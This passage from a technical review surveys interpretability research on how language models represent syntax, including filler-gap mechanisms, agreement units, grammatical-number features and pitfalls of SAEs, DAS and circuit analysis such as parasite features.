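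The sharing was incomplete. Transfer weakened when the filler changed from a person to a thing ("who" to "what"), even within one construction, although this difference matters little in standard accounts of these sentences. Embedded questions and relative clauses also gained little from directions trained on the other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions appear often enough for models to develop robust mechanisms for them, and that models reuse these mechanisms for rare constructions that resemble the common ones. Pseudo-clefts fit this account well, since they are rare, look like questions and benefited a great deal. Topicalisation ("Actually, the boy the man liked") is also rare but benefited little, which Boguraev and colleagues attribute to its dissimilarity to the other constructions. The frequency account is still a hypothesis, because it rests on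 seven constructions and Boguraev and colleagues explained the exceptions only after finding them.

Directions from one-clause sentences transferred less well to sentences where a second clause separated the filler from its gap, as in "I know who the boy said that the man liked". Transfer was strong up to "boy", before anything shows that a second clause is coming. It fell at "said" and recovered by "liked", where the gap becomes possible.

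### Three attention heads

Two constructions could produce similar activity at a word through quite different components. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore patched individual attention heads and layers, which requires no training. They built seven filler-gap constructions and eight with negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context. A control used knowledge of capital cities, with a similar distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Some examples:

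| Construction | Opening in its two versions | Continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | The man knows who / that the teacher liked | full stop / her |
| Cleft | It was the man / clear that the boss scared | full stop / him |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who / That the dancer is listening to | is / you |
| Negation | No / The students have liked | any / some |
| Conditional | The host will sleep if / while the guest eats | any / some |
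| Superlative | This is the fastest / fast kid that had liked | any / some |
| Control | Paris / Rome is the capital of | France / Italy |

In Pythia-1b, patching at the last word of the filler-gap openings had a large effect for only a few attention heads, and they were the same ones in all seven constructions. The most important were heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero). The sentences about capitals showed a different pattern, so these heads do not simply carry forward whatever information matters.

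Kumon and Yanaka reconstruct a three-step flow of information. Early layers process the filler at its own position, the heads in the middle layers move the information to the verb, and later layers turn it into a prediction. The model depended on the same three heads for twenty natural sentences with embedded questions from a collection of parsed English web text. Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion also had shared mechanisms, but in earlier layers than Pythia-1b.

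This common mechanism developed at different speeds for different constructions. Embedded questions are about 15 times as frequent as pseudo-clefts in the same collection. In Pythia-1b, the patching scores for embedded questions were close to their final level by training step 4,000, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. This is consistent with frequency affecting the speed, but comparing two constructions cannot separate frequency from their other differences.

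Patching cannot detect early features in a shared opening such as "The man knows", so these results are not evidence against such features. A model could use a shared mechanism for fillers and still have its preference shifted by an irrelevant opening word.

### "Any" and "ever"

"No students have liked any" can begin a grammatical sentence, but "The students have liked any" normally cannot. An influential account from 1979 attributes this to downward entailment, a property of the context. "No student owns a dog" implies "No student owns a poodle", but "The student owns a dog" does not imply "The student owns a poodle". A model that tracked this property could treat negation, conditionals and several other contexts alike. In 2021, Jumelet and colleagues reported signs of such a uniform mechanism in a small LSTM.

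Testing these sentences took a different measure. "Some" is usually acceptable in both versions, so comparing "any" with "some" would say little about grammar. Kumon and Yanaka instead compared the probability of "any" across the two versions:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{any}\mid\text{No}\dots)}{P(\text{any}\mid\text{The}\dots)} - \log\frac{P'(\text{any}\mid\text{No}\dots)}{P'(\text{any}\mid\text{The}\dots)}$$

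*P′* is the probability after exchanging a component's activity between the two sentences. If "any" is ten times as probable after "No" and the exchange reduces the ratio to two, the score is ln 5, or about 1.6.

The eight contexts did not share a set of important components. The information reached the last word in earlier layers with "No" than in other contexts. Conditionals and superlatives differed in which layers mattered most at that word. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these items combine syntax and meaning in ways that vary with the context.

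There may also be no single abstraction. Questions allow "any" without being downward entailing, and later linguists replaced the 1979 account with finer distinctions between contexts and between the items themselves, so a competent speaker might need several mechanisms too. Patching identifies the route information takes, but different routes could produce the same signal. Training a direction on some of these contexts and applying it to the others, as Boguraev and colleagues did for fillers, would test whether they do. Kumon and Yanaka compared patterns of scores but gave no overall measure of similarity, so it is hard to say how much less unified these contexts are than the filler-gap constructions.

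### New words and louder heads

Kumon and Yanaka also checked whether DAS finds the same mechanism as patching. They prepared test sentences with entirely new vocabulary and a new template for each construction. Patching gave consistent results on familiar and new sentences. The DAS directions lost much of their effect on the new ones, which suggests that training fitted them partly to particular words or sentence patterns. The vocabulary and templates changed together, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

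DAS also showed a smaller effect in the attention layers than patching did, even on familiar vocabulary, and the gap was largest in the early and middle layers. A researcher who relied on DAS alone could have placed the mechanism too late in the network. Applying DAS to individual heads brought the results closer to those of patching.

In the earlier study, Boguraev and colleagues kept their test sentences out of training but drew them from the same templates as the training sentences. The weaker transfer between "who" and "what" could therefore come from the model or from directions that had adapted to the training words. Their main conclusion is safer because they also found shared filler-gap mechanisms with patching, which required no training.

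If the three heads matter for grammar in general use, strengthening them should improve a model's scores. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activity by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested Pythia-1b on BLiMP. Factors above 1 raised accuracy on the filler-gap sets, or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. The improvement extended to subject gaps and gaps after prepositions, although the sentences used to identify the heads contained only object gaps. Results were similar overall on SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests based on surprisal.

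Island effects, binding, quantifiers and negative polarity improved noticeably too. Subject-verb agreement also improved, but only in the sets where an attractor comes between the subject and the verb. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the heads may handle structural relations more generally. It is unclear how these heads help with agreement, since the heads that carry most of the information about the subject's number in Pythia-1b are in layers 13 and 15.

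In an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, scaling the corresponding heads by 1.5 raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, and scaling them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. Even the highest score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kumon and Yanaka do not report results for amplifying other heads, which would be the natural control. Without it, the gains across many parts of BLiMP do not show that amplifying these three heads helps more than amplifying others would.

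### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly but less deeply, using all 67 BLiMP sets and seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, from GPT-2 XL to Mistral 7B. A unit here is one entry in the residual stream at one layer. For each set, they recorded every unit's activity at the last token of each sentence and kept the 1% of units that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

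The units selected using different halves of a set overlapped by 63% to 95% on average, depending on the set, compared with 1% expected by chance. Setting a set's units to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs from that set by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for random units. The loss varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B but only 0.8 in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, where the effects were inconsistent.

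The overlap between different sets shows how far the models share units:

| Kind of agreement | With sets of the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("that chair") | 69% | 22% | 8% |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40% | 23% | 7% |
| Anaphor ("girls ... themselves") | 23% | 15% | 6% |

Three kinds of agreement that involve different words and positions share more units with one another than with the rest of grammar. No unit in any model belonged to all 67 sets, which is evidence against a general detector of good syntax.

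A control for meaning makes the result less clear. Kryvosheieva and colleagues changed the meaning of grammatical sentences, but not the grammar, by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. The researchers take this lower overlap as evidence that the agreement units are mainly syntactic. But the agreement units' overlap with the units for anaphor agreement is only slightly higher, at 15%, and their overlap with the units for other grammatical phenomena is below 13%. Some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word.

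The ablations also tested each group of units only on the phenomenon used to select it. The most important missing comparison here is whether removing the units for subject-verb agreement ("the keys are") makes a model worse at reflexive agreement ("themselves"). Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their analyses as primarily correlational and call for further interventions on the shared units.

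They repeated the analysis in Russian and Chinese with Gemma 3 4B. In Russian, each kind of agreement shared 22 to 26% of its units with other kinds and 16 to 19% with other phenomena, a smaller contrast than in English. They report that the pattern also holds in Chinese, but their figures support this only within each kind of agreement. Different kinds shared between 0.5% and 2.5% of their units, about the same as with unrelated phenomena. Chinese classifiers, which agree with a noun's shape or animacy, may have little in common with pronouns that agree in number.

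Among 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46). Related languages also share vocabulary and word endings, so the correlation alone does not show that the shared units reflect grammar.

### Plural as the marked number

The features behind number agreement are easier to interpret than these units. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) examined Llama-3.1-8b and the two models from the garden-path study, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They trained SAEs on the models' embeddings, which do not yet reflect context.

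To avoid results that depend on one verb, their measure *B* combines a model's preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs. They then gave a feature on a plural subject the value it has on the matching singular one and computed

$$\text{strength} = \frac{B(\text{plural, feature changed}) - B(\text{plural})}{B(\text{singular}) - B(\text{plural})}$$

A strength of 0.5 means that changing this one feature moves the verb preference halfway from plural to singular. The reverse change gives a second score. In sentences such as "The man in the park", the strongest feature in each model had these effects:

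| Model | Plural subject made singular | Singular subject made plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Nearly all the important features were active on plural nouns and weak on singular ones. The only exception in the embeddings was a singular feature in Llama-3.1-8b. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. This is consistent with Pythia-1b's circuit, which represents a singular subject mostly by the absence of plural activity.

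The abstraction is less unified in Pythia-70m, which has several plural features that respond to different sets of words. One responds mainly to people ("teachers", "voters"), another to objects ("lamps" and "cables" would be typical) and a third to words from art and religion. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b have fewer grammatical-number features that affect verbs, and one feature dominates in each. Solinsky and Pakhomov interpret this as the representation becoming simpler with scale, but the models also differ in training data, vocabulary and SAE size.

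When the main subject of a sentence is plural, Pythia-70m copies a plural feature onto all the words of a following relative clause. This helps it choose the main verb later, such as "are" in "The boys that the mother sees are here". But the verb right after "mother" must agree with it, and the copied feature pushes the model towards a plural verb. Removing the feature at "mother" strengthened the model's preference for singular verbs.

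The first word relevant to the verb after "mother" is "mother" itself, and "boys" comes before it, so a signal that starts at "boys" and changes the choice of verb has the timing of an early feature. The signal is irrelevant to this verb, but it is a correct grammatical abstraction that the model needs for another one. An abstraction can therefore cause interference that looks like a crude heuristic. Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature only at "mother", so their experiment does not measure the effect of its activity on the earlier words.

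They could not find out how the model selects the subject. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to determine which tokens it draws information from, so they expected these vectors to contain a feature for subjects. They removed each of 1,024 SAE features from the query of one important head. In 11.0% of cases, this cut the link between the plural noun and the plural verb by more than half. Removing random directions did so in 11.6% of cases, so the SAE features were no more informative.

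### The search for features that mark errors

If a model represents number and fillers, it might also represent that a sentence has broken a grammatical rule. Hardy and Padó looked for features that represent such violations in six models and found hardly any that passed their tests.

They ranked each SAE feature *j* with a sensitivity score, calculated separately for four layers of each model:

$$\Phi_j = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z^{\text{bad}}_{i,t,j} - z^{\text{good}}_{i,t,j}\right)$$

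Here *z* is the feature's activity at word *t* of sentence *i*, *N* is the number of sentence pairs and *T* is the length of the sentences. A high score means the feature is more active in the ungrammatical sentences. Because the sum covers all words, it can favour broad features over precise ones. For example, a detector that rises by 5 on the error alone adds 5 to the sum, while a broad feature that rises by 1 on each of six words from the error onwards adds 6.

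They ablated the top features together and applied their three criteria. An ablation counted as sparing grammatical sentences if it changed the sentences' log probability by less than 0.05 and did so no differently than ablating random features. The table shows how many of the 13 phenomena met each criterion in at least one layer. "9 of 11" means that 11 phenomena had an effect of the right size, and 9 of those also met the requirement for the statistical comparison with random features.

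| Criterion | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 2B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises ungrammatical sentences | 9 of 11 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Spares grammatical sentences | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Greater effect on ungrammatical ones | 5 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 9 |
| All three in the same layer | 1 of 2 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

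The selected features clearly influence the models, but they usually affect grammatical sentences as well. Hardy and Padó report that one phenomenon in GPT-2 met all three criteria, but they do not name it. Their detailed results for GPT-2 show no such phenomenon, even though they chose the layer with the most passes for each phenomenon. They attribute the differences between the two sets of results to how they selected layers. The single success is therefore weak evidence on its own.

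Some of the failures are also less telling than they look. The printed formula for the third criterion is

$$M_{\text{pref}} = \log P'(\text{bad}) - \log P'(\text{good}) > 0$$

where *P′* is the probability after the ablation. This does not measure how much the ablation changed each sentence. It requires the altered model to prefer the ungrammatical sentences on average. For determiner-noun agreement in GPT-2, removing the features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and that of grammatical ones by 0.046, much as one would expect from an error detector. The phenomenon still failed, because the model continued to favour the grammatical sentences by 0.52. It also failed the criterion for sparing grammatical sentences. Its 0.046 was within the limit but differed significantly from the 0.018 for random features.

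Negative polarity, by contrast, met the sign requirement with a value of 3.90, but removing random features gave nearly the same value, 3.82.

A deeper difficulty concerns timing. In the pair "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", the model computes the probability of the verb at "casseroles". Both sentences are identical up to that word, so nothing there contributes to Φ. A feature that stands out because it responds to "disgusts" responds too late to have made "disgusts" improbable, and it can affect only the words that follow. The verb's low probability has to come from activity that favours "disgust", such as the plural signal on "casseroles". (Hardy and Padó removed the chosen features at every word, so one that also happened to be active on "casseroles" could still affect the verb.)

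A model can therefore predict the right verb through an abstraction like plural number without having a feature for errors. The negative result is evidence against a single internal marker of ungrammaticality, or at least one that SAEs can isolate, but we can infer little from it about whether models represent the relations that make a sentence grammatical.

### Different answers for different phenomena

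Most researchers who look for syntax in language models report finding it. *The Grammar of Transformers* reviews 337 articles that appeared up to July 2025. Of 140 studies that examined internal mechanisms, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, and 85% of 147 probing studies recovered syntactic information. These figures count the researchers' own conclusions, and the review warns that positive findings are easier to publish. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and 69% of the articles deal only with English. The review also classifies 81% of the work on mechanisms as purely observational, so the high percentages are better evidence that researchers can read syntactic information from models' activity than that models use it.

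The review's BLiMP results are more useful for comparing phenomena. Typical models score above 85% on each kind of agreement but below 75% on negative polarity, binding, quantifiers and island effects. Probing studies show no such difference, which is another reason not to treat successful probing as a measure of how well a model handles a construction.

There is strong evidence that models use an abstraction for number agreement. In several models, changing an internal plural signal changes the verb, and the same signal works across many nouns and verbs. It is less certain that agreement in reflexives like "themselves" and determiner-noun pairs like "that chair" depends on this signal, because the evidence for shared units is mostly correlational.

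Filler-gap sentences provide the best evidence that one mechanism serves constructions with different surface forms, at least in Pythia and Gemma 3. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for BLiMP's filler-gap sets had only 13% overlap with each other, compared with 5% overlap with those for other phenomena. This is consistent with the constructions sharing attention heads, because the study measured units at the end of the sentence, after the heads had acted.

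For negative polarity, the same study found an overlap of 7% within the category and 3% outside it. Together with the patching results and the lower scores, this makes it unlikely that the models tested use a single mechanism for negative polarity, though they could still use a set of narrower ones.

Garden-path sentences fall in between. Pythia-70m's subject and object detectors reversed the model's preferences in thousands of sentences, but those sentences used only two constructions. Hanna and Mueller did not test whether the same subject detectors help the model find the subject for agreement, the step that neither Yao and colleagues nor Solinsky and Pakhomov could explain.

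## How far evidence from inside a model can be trusted

The evidence for early features and grammatical abstractions depends on tools that can mislead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can make a model appear to rely on an irrelevant word when it does not. A trained search such as distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a grammatical variable that the model never uses.

### Features that are active almost everywhere

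Suppose a feature is active on 90% of all words. If its activity is independent from word to word, it has a 99.9% chance of being active on at least one of the three words before the verb in "After the politician signed the bill". With a high enough score, it would count as an early feature. But its timing would mean very little, because it is active on most of the later words too.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt found such features in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 features in each of 32 layers (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026). One feature in layer 15, whose automatic label mentions climate change, is active on 96.67% of tokens. Other features respond very strongly to the marker that opens every text. A layer-1 feature meant to detect the word "this" reaches an activity of 245 on that marker, and a layer-20 feature for weight loss reaches 100.5.

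Nothing comes before the marker, so a feature's activity there is the same whatever sentence follows and cannot carry a shortcut based on "politician". The feature can still get a high attribution score, because the score multiplies its activity by an average slope. For example, an activity of 245 and a slope of 0.0005 give a score of 0.12, above the threshold of 0.1 that Hanna and Mueller used for Pythia-70m. (Activity is on a different scale in each SAE, so this only illustrates the arithmetic.) Setting the feature to zero would also put the model in a state that no real text produces, which alone might change the output.

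A feature can be constantly active without the SAE being at fault. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) classifies features that are active on a large share of tokens, and its categories include signals for a word's position in the text. A position feature could be real, influential and active before the verb without being a grammatical shortcut. Hanna and Mueller excluded features that were active on almost all text from their labelled groups, but it is unclear whether their remark about early activity covers those features.

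It would help to report how often each early feature is active in ordinary text, and whether it also appears in circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks, built from attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process words one at a time). The circuits overlapped heavily because they contained largely the same MLP blocks. Removing the recurring components lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. A component can therefore be important to the model without explaining much about how the model does a particular task.

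### Splitting, absorption and misleading labels

The number of features in a circuit depends on the SAE as well as the model. Larger SAEs tend to split general features into narrower ones. Ronge and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which one feature for San Francisco became two in a larger SAE and eleven in an even larger one.

Suppose an early signal has a total effect of 0.33, and a circuit includes only features whose effect exceeds a threshold of 0.1. The signal adds one feature to the circuit if a single feature carries it, and two if two features share it equally. If eleven features share it equally, it adds none, because each has an effect of only 0.03. The model is the same in all three cases, so the total effect of early features is more informative than their number.

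Splitting also makes labels less reliable. Ronge and colleagues took five coffee-related features from one layer and chose ten words or phrases to fit each label. The intended feature was the most active for only two of the five lists. One feature, whose label mentions wine and coffee, did not respond to "coffee" by itself but did respond after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". Another coffee feature responded to the letters "coff" in "coffin". These are examples from one model and do not give an error rate.

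*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) looked for the features that best predict the labels in a range of datasets. Some of these features had wrong automatic descriptions, and others seemed unrelated to what the dataset was about. The two cases are easy to confuse, because a feature with a useful grammatical role will look spurious if its description says something else.

Absorption can cause this kind of confusion. In absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2025, a general feature stays off in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature has taken over its role there. For example, an SAE's feature for plural nouns might stay off at "politicians" because the detector for that word already includes the plural signal. Ablating the word detector would then remove grammatical information, even though its label would mention only a word. Some of the word detectors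 in the garden-path circuits could have absorbed grammatical features in this way.

A convincing label for a feature does not show that the network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic measures of feature interpretability do not separate trained networks from networks with random weights. A random network still receives a different list of numbers for each word, so an SAE could find a clean detector for "the" in its activity. Finding such a detector in Pythia-70m is therefore weak evidence about what training produced. The detector's effect on the choice between the comma and "was" is better evidence, because an untrained model has no real preference to influence.

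### What an incomplete circuit supports

Hanna and Mueller's circuits had faithfulness values from 0.07 to 3.48. A circuit with a value well below 1 doesn't show what the rest of the mechanism is like.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 40 of a circuit's 100 features are early, and that it would take another 500 features to bring its faithfulness close to 1. The original circuit is compatible with a share of early features in the larger circuit anywhere from 7%, if none of the added features are early, to 90%, if all of them are.

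A value far above 1 is no more informative. Even a value of exactly 1 can be misleading, because faithfulness is an average. A circuit with a faithfulness of 3 on one sentence and −1 on another averages 1 but doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on either.

The value also depends on which connections the researchers leave active. Suppose an attention head sends its output to twenty later components, and a search selects only one of those connections for the circuit. A strict test keeps that one connection, while a lenient test keeps all twenty. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the lenient test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Hanna and Mueller chose which features to keep and left the connections between them intact, so their test was lenient. The 85-point figure comes from a different task and different components,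 so it cannot be used to correct the garden-path values.

Low faithfulness does not invalidate a direct test of a single feature. If switching off a feature at "politician" changes the prediction in an otherwise intact model, that result is still valid even if nobody has found a faithful circuit.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit with perfect accuracy may not be the only one that works. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They trained a search to find a small set of connections that could do the task with everything else set to zero. Then they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing the same connections.

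| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those found in either one. In another experiment, the search found a circuit with only three connections. When Chen and colleagues excluded any one of the three, the search still found a good circuit.

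Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one valid account of a behaviour among many. A more cautious reading is that GPT-2 contains several sets of connections that can do the task, since the search selected them for that ability. This doesn't establish that the complete model uses both sets, but the last row of the table suggests that it does, because removing either one leaves the model slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. To confirm this, one would have to compare the result with that of removing the same number of random connections.

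Different circuits can also perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues used a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" appears, "A B C" appears again later, and the model should predict "D". They varied only how common the tokens were, using four frequency ranges and a mixed control. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

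Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different but worked on one another's tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules.

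A model sometimes uses different mechanisms within one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, including active and passive versions, and found that a circuit for one variant often failed on another. Testing each circuit on the other variant's sentences is therefore more informative than counting the components the circuits share.

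Hanna and Mueller found no shared features between Gemma-2-2b's question-answering and next-word circuits for garden-path sentences. This does not by itself show that the model uses different computations for the two tasks, and their ablations are better evidence on that question.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If the same is true of garden-path sentences, there are probably several circuits for "After the politician arrived the bill", where Pythia-70m's prediction is almost evenly split.

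Makou and colleagues did not look for differences between word positions or between features inside a component, so their results are not direct evidence about early-firing features. The results are still a reason not to treat a feature as essential just because one search selected it.

Similar mechanisms can also appear in different layers of different models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads that focus on the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, but the layers they appeared in varied more. A finding about what early features do could therefore hold in other models even if the features are in different layers.

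### How a parasite feature works

The opposite mistake is to find grammar that a model does not use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how DAS and similar methods can lead to this mistake. Boguraev and Mahowald, who had used DAS on filler-gap sentences, co-wrote the paper.

Their example is a false rule of English in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine subject takes "are". A competent model gives "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". A search of such a model should therefore find no variable that makes the verb depend on gender.

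Sutter and colleagues imagine adding one neuron to such a model. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour stays the same. The model also has a direction that controls the number of the verb. Suppose that negative values on this direction produce "is" and positive values produce "are". The activity at the subject then has two relevant parts, gender first and number second:

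$$\text{man} = (-1, -1) \qquad \text{woman} = (1, -1)$$

If we copy all of the activity at "woman" into the sentence about the man, the result is (1, −1), and the model still predicts "is". DAS instead copies only part of the activity. The general form of the swap is

$$\mathbf{b}' = \mathbf{b} + \left(\mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{b})\right)\mathbf{w}$$

The swap measures how much the other sentence's activity **s** differs from the original activity **b** along **r**, then adds that difference along **w**. In ordinary DAS, **r** and **w** are the same direction.

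Suppose that direction lies halfway between gender and number, so **r** = **w** = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between "woman" and "man" is (2, 0), so the swap adds (1, 1). The new activity is (0, 0), which is on the border between predicting "is" and predicting "are". If the gender neuron had values of −3 and 3, the swap would add (3, 3) and produce (0, 2), and the model would predict "are".

A more flexible linear map can use different directions for **r** and **w**. With **r** = (1, 0) and **w** = (1, 1), the swap adds (2, 2) to the original activity and produces (1, 1). The model now predicts "are" even with the smaller gender values. Gender seems to control the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing in the model itself.

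Sutter and colleagues call the combined variable a parasite feature. It joins a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs, to an unrelated steering direction, which changes the output. This does not require an artificial neuron in real models, because they have to represent gender to choose between "he" and "she", and number to choose between "is" and "are".

Sutter and colleagues also prove when a suitable map must exist. Let λ be the amount by which the map amplifies the difference in gender when it changes the number. λ has to be large enough for a swap between "man" and "woman" to change the verb, but small enough for a swap between two masculine nouns to leave it alone. If the two directions are perpendicular, this requires

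$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max}+\delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} < \lambda < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

The left side depends on how far the swap has to move the activity (ε<sub>max</sub> + δ<sub>steer</sub>) and how well the inputs are separated by gender (δ<sub>disc</sub>). On the right side, ε<sub>gap</sub> is the smallest distance from any input to a threshold where the output could change, and ε<sub>spread</sub> is the largest difference between inputs of the same gender. With the invented values ε<sub>max</sub> = 1, δ<sub>steer</sub> = 0.5, δ<sub>disc</sub> = 1, ε<sub>gap</sub> = 0.5 and ε<sub>spread</sub> = 0.2, any λ from just above 0.75 to just below 2.5 will work. Sutter and colleagues expect many pairs of unrelated properties to meet the condition, because inputs naturally cluster by their properties. They prove a similar result for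 ordinary DAS, but under stricter conditions.

### The agreement and addition experiments

Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to find the false gender rule in Pythia-1b. They used 400 pairs for training and 50 new pairs for testing. Their more flexible map adds a linear step in two dimensions to the rotation that DAS uses. It produced strong effects, and larger ones than ordinary DAS. They also tested two other models, and the table gives the best result in any layer as a change in log odds:

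| Model | Ordinary DAS | More flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A score of 2.53 means the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 12.5. The flexible map scored 4.3 on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1b, a factor of about 74. The false rule had a smaller effect, but it could easily look convincing without this comparison. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether ordinary DAS had also found a parasite in GPT-2 Medium.

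To distinguish a parasite from a real variable, they moved test sentences to different points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. With genuine number agreement, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. With the gender rule, masculine and feminine sentences were clearly separated but both lay in a region where the verb did not change. To change the verb, they had to move the sentences perpendicular to the direction that separated masculine from feminine.

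The second task was two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8b, where the hypothesis is more plausible. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model has a variable for carrying, copying its value from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. An earlier benchmark had proposed such a variable, which the flexible map could find but ordinary DAS could not.

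Sutter and colleagues tested whether the model needed the two dimensions that the map had found. Removing them lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than the control would suggest, but far too small for a variable on which about half of additions would depend. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the removal.

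In their other check, they trained the map to make the carry variable change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, although carrying should change it by 10. The map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number, so the original success with 10 is poor evidence of a real carry variable. The model might still represent carrying in some other form, perhaps a non-linear one.

Testing on new vocabulary does not solve this problem. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make the sentiment of a sentence depend on whether its subject was food or entertainment. The test sentences used only new nouns and adjectives, such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding." The swap still made the target sentiment 37 times as probable relative to the other. Held-out vocabulary can expose a map that has adapted to particular words, as in Kumon and Yanaka's experiments with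 DAS, but a parasite can also work on new words.

### When an intervention counts as an illusion

Makelov and colleagues had described a closely related problem in 2024, which they called an interpretability illusion. In their version, one direction separates the inputs but does not affect the output. Another direction could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it does not vary on normal inputs. A swap along a direction between the two activates the dormant one and changes the output.

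They considered such a result unfaithful because it relies on activity that the rest of the model ignores. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this alone does not make it an illusion, because a direction that the model uses may include a part that later layers ignore, and a valid swap could change that part too.

The reply does not settle the case of parasite features. The model does use gender, to choose pronouns, and the number direction is not dormant. Sutter and colleagues object to joining the two because the model does not connect them itself. They admit that it is hard to define when two directions operate independently inside a network. Grammar makes the answer clear for gender and number, but carrying and the tens digit are related in arithmetic, so the argument there depends much more on the experiments.

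Copying all the activity, as in the example with "man" and "woman", is a useful check for a grammatical variable. If copying all of it does not change the verb but copying only along the trained direction does, the direction may be spurious. Pythia-1b's number agreement result passes this check, because copying the whole attention head's activity had about the same effect as copying along the direction that DAS found. The filler-gap results from patching do not have this problem, because they involved no trained direction.

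Sutter and colleagues suggest that SAEs could also combine unrelated directions in one feature. An SAE does have separate weights for detecting a feature and for writing it back into the model's activity, but it is trained to reconstruct that activity accurately, not to change a particular verb. Hanna and Mueller's subject and object detectors reversed thousands of garden-path predictions, an effect that their training had not directly rewarded. Such a combination is therefore less likely than with DAS, though not impossible.

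### Controls for internal methods

No single control addresses all these errors. The table lists the main ones and the results that would cast doubt on a finding.

| Possible error | Control | Result that would cast doubt on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Any intervention disturbs the output | Ablate random features that are active on the same words | The output changes by about as much |
| The feature is active everywhere | Measure its activity in ordinary text and look for it in unrelated tasks | It appears in most of them |
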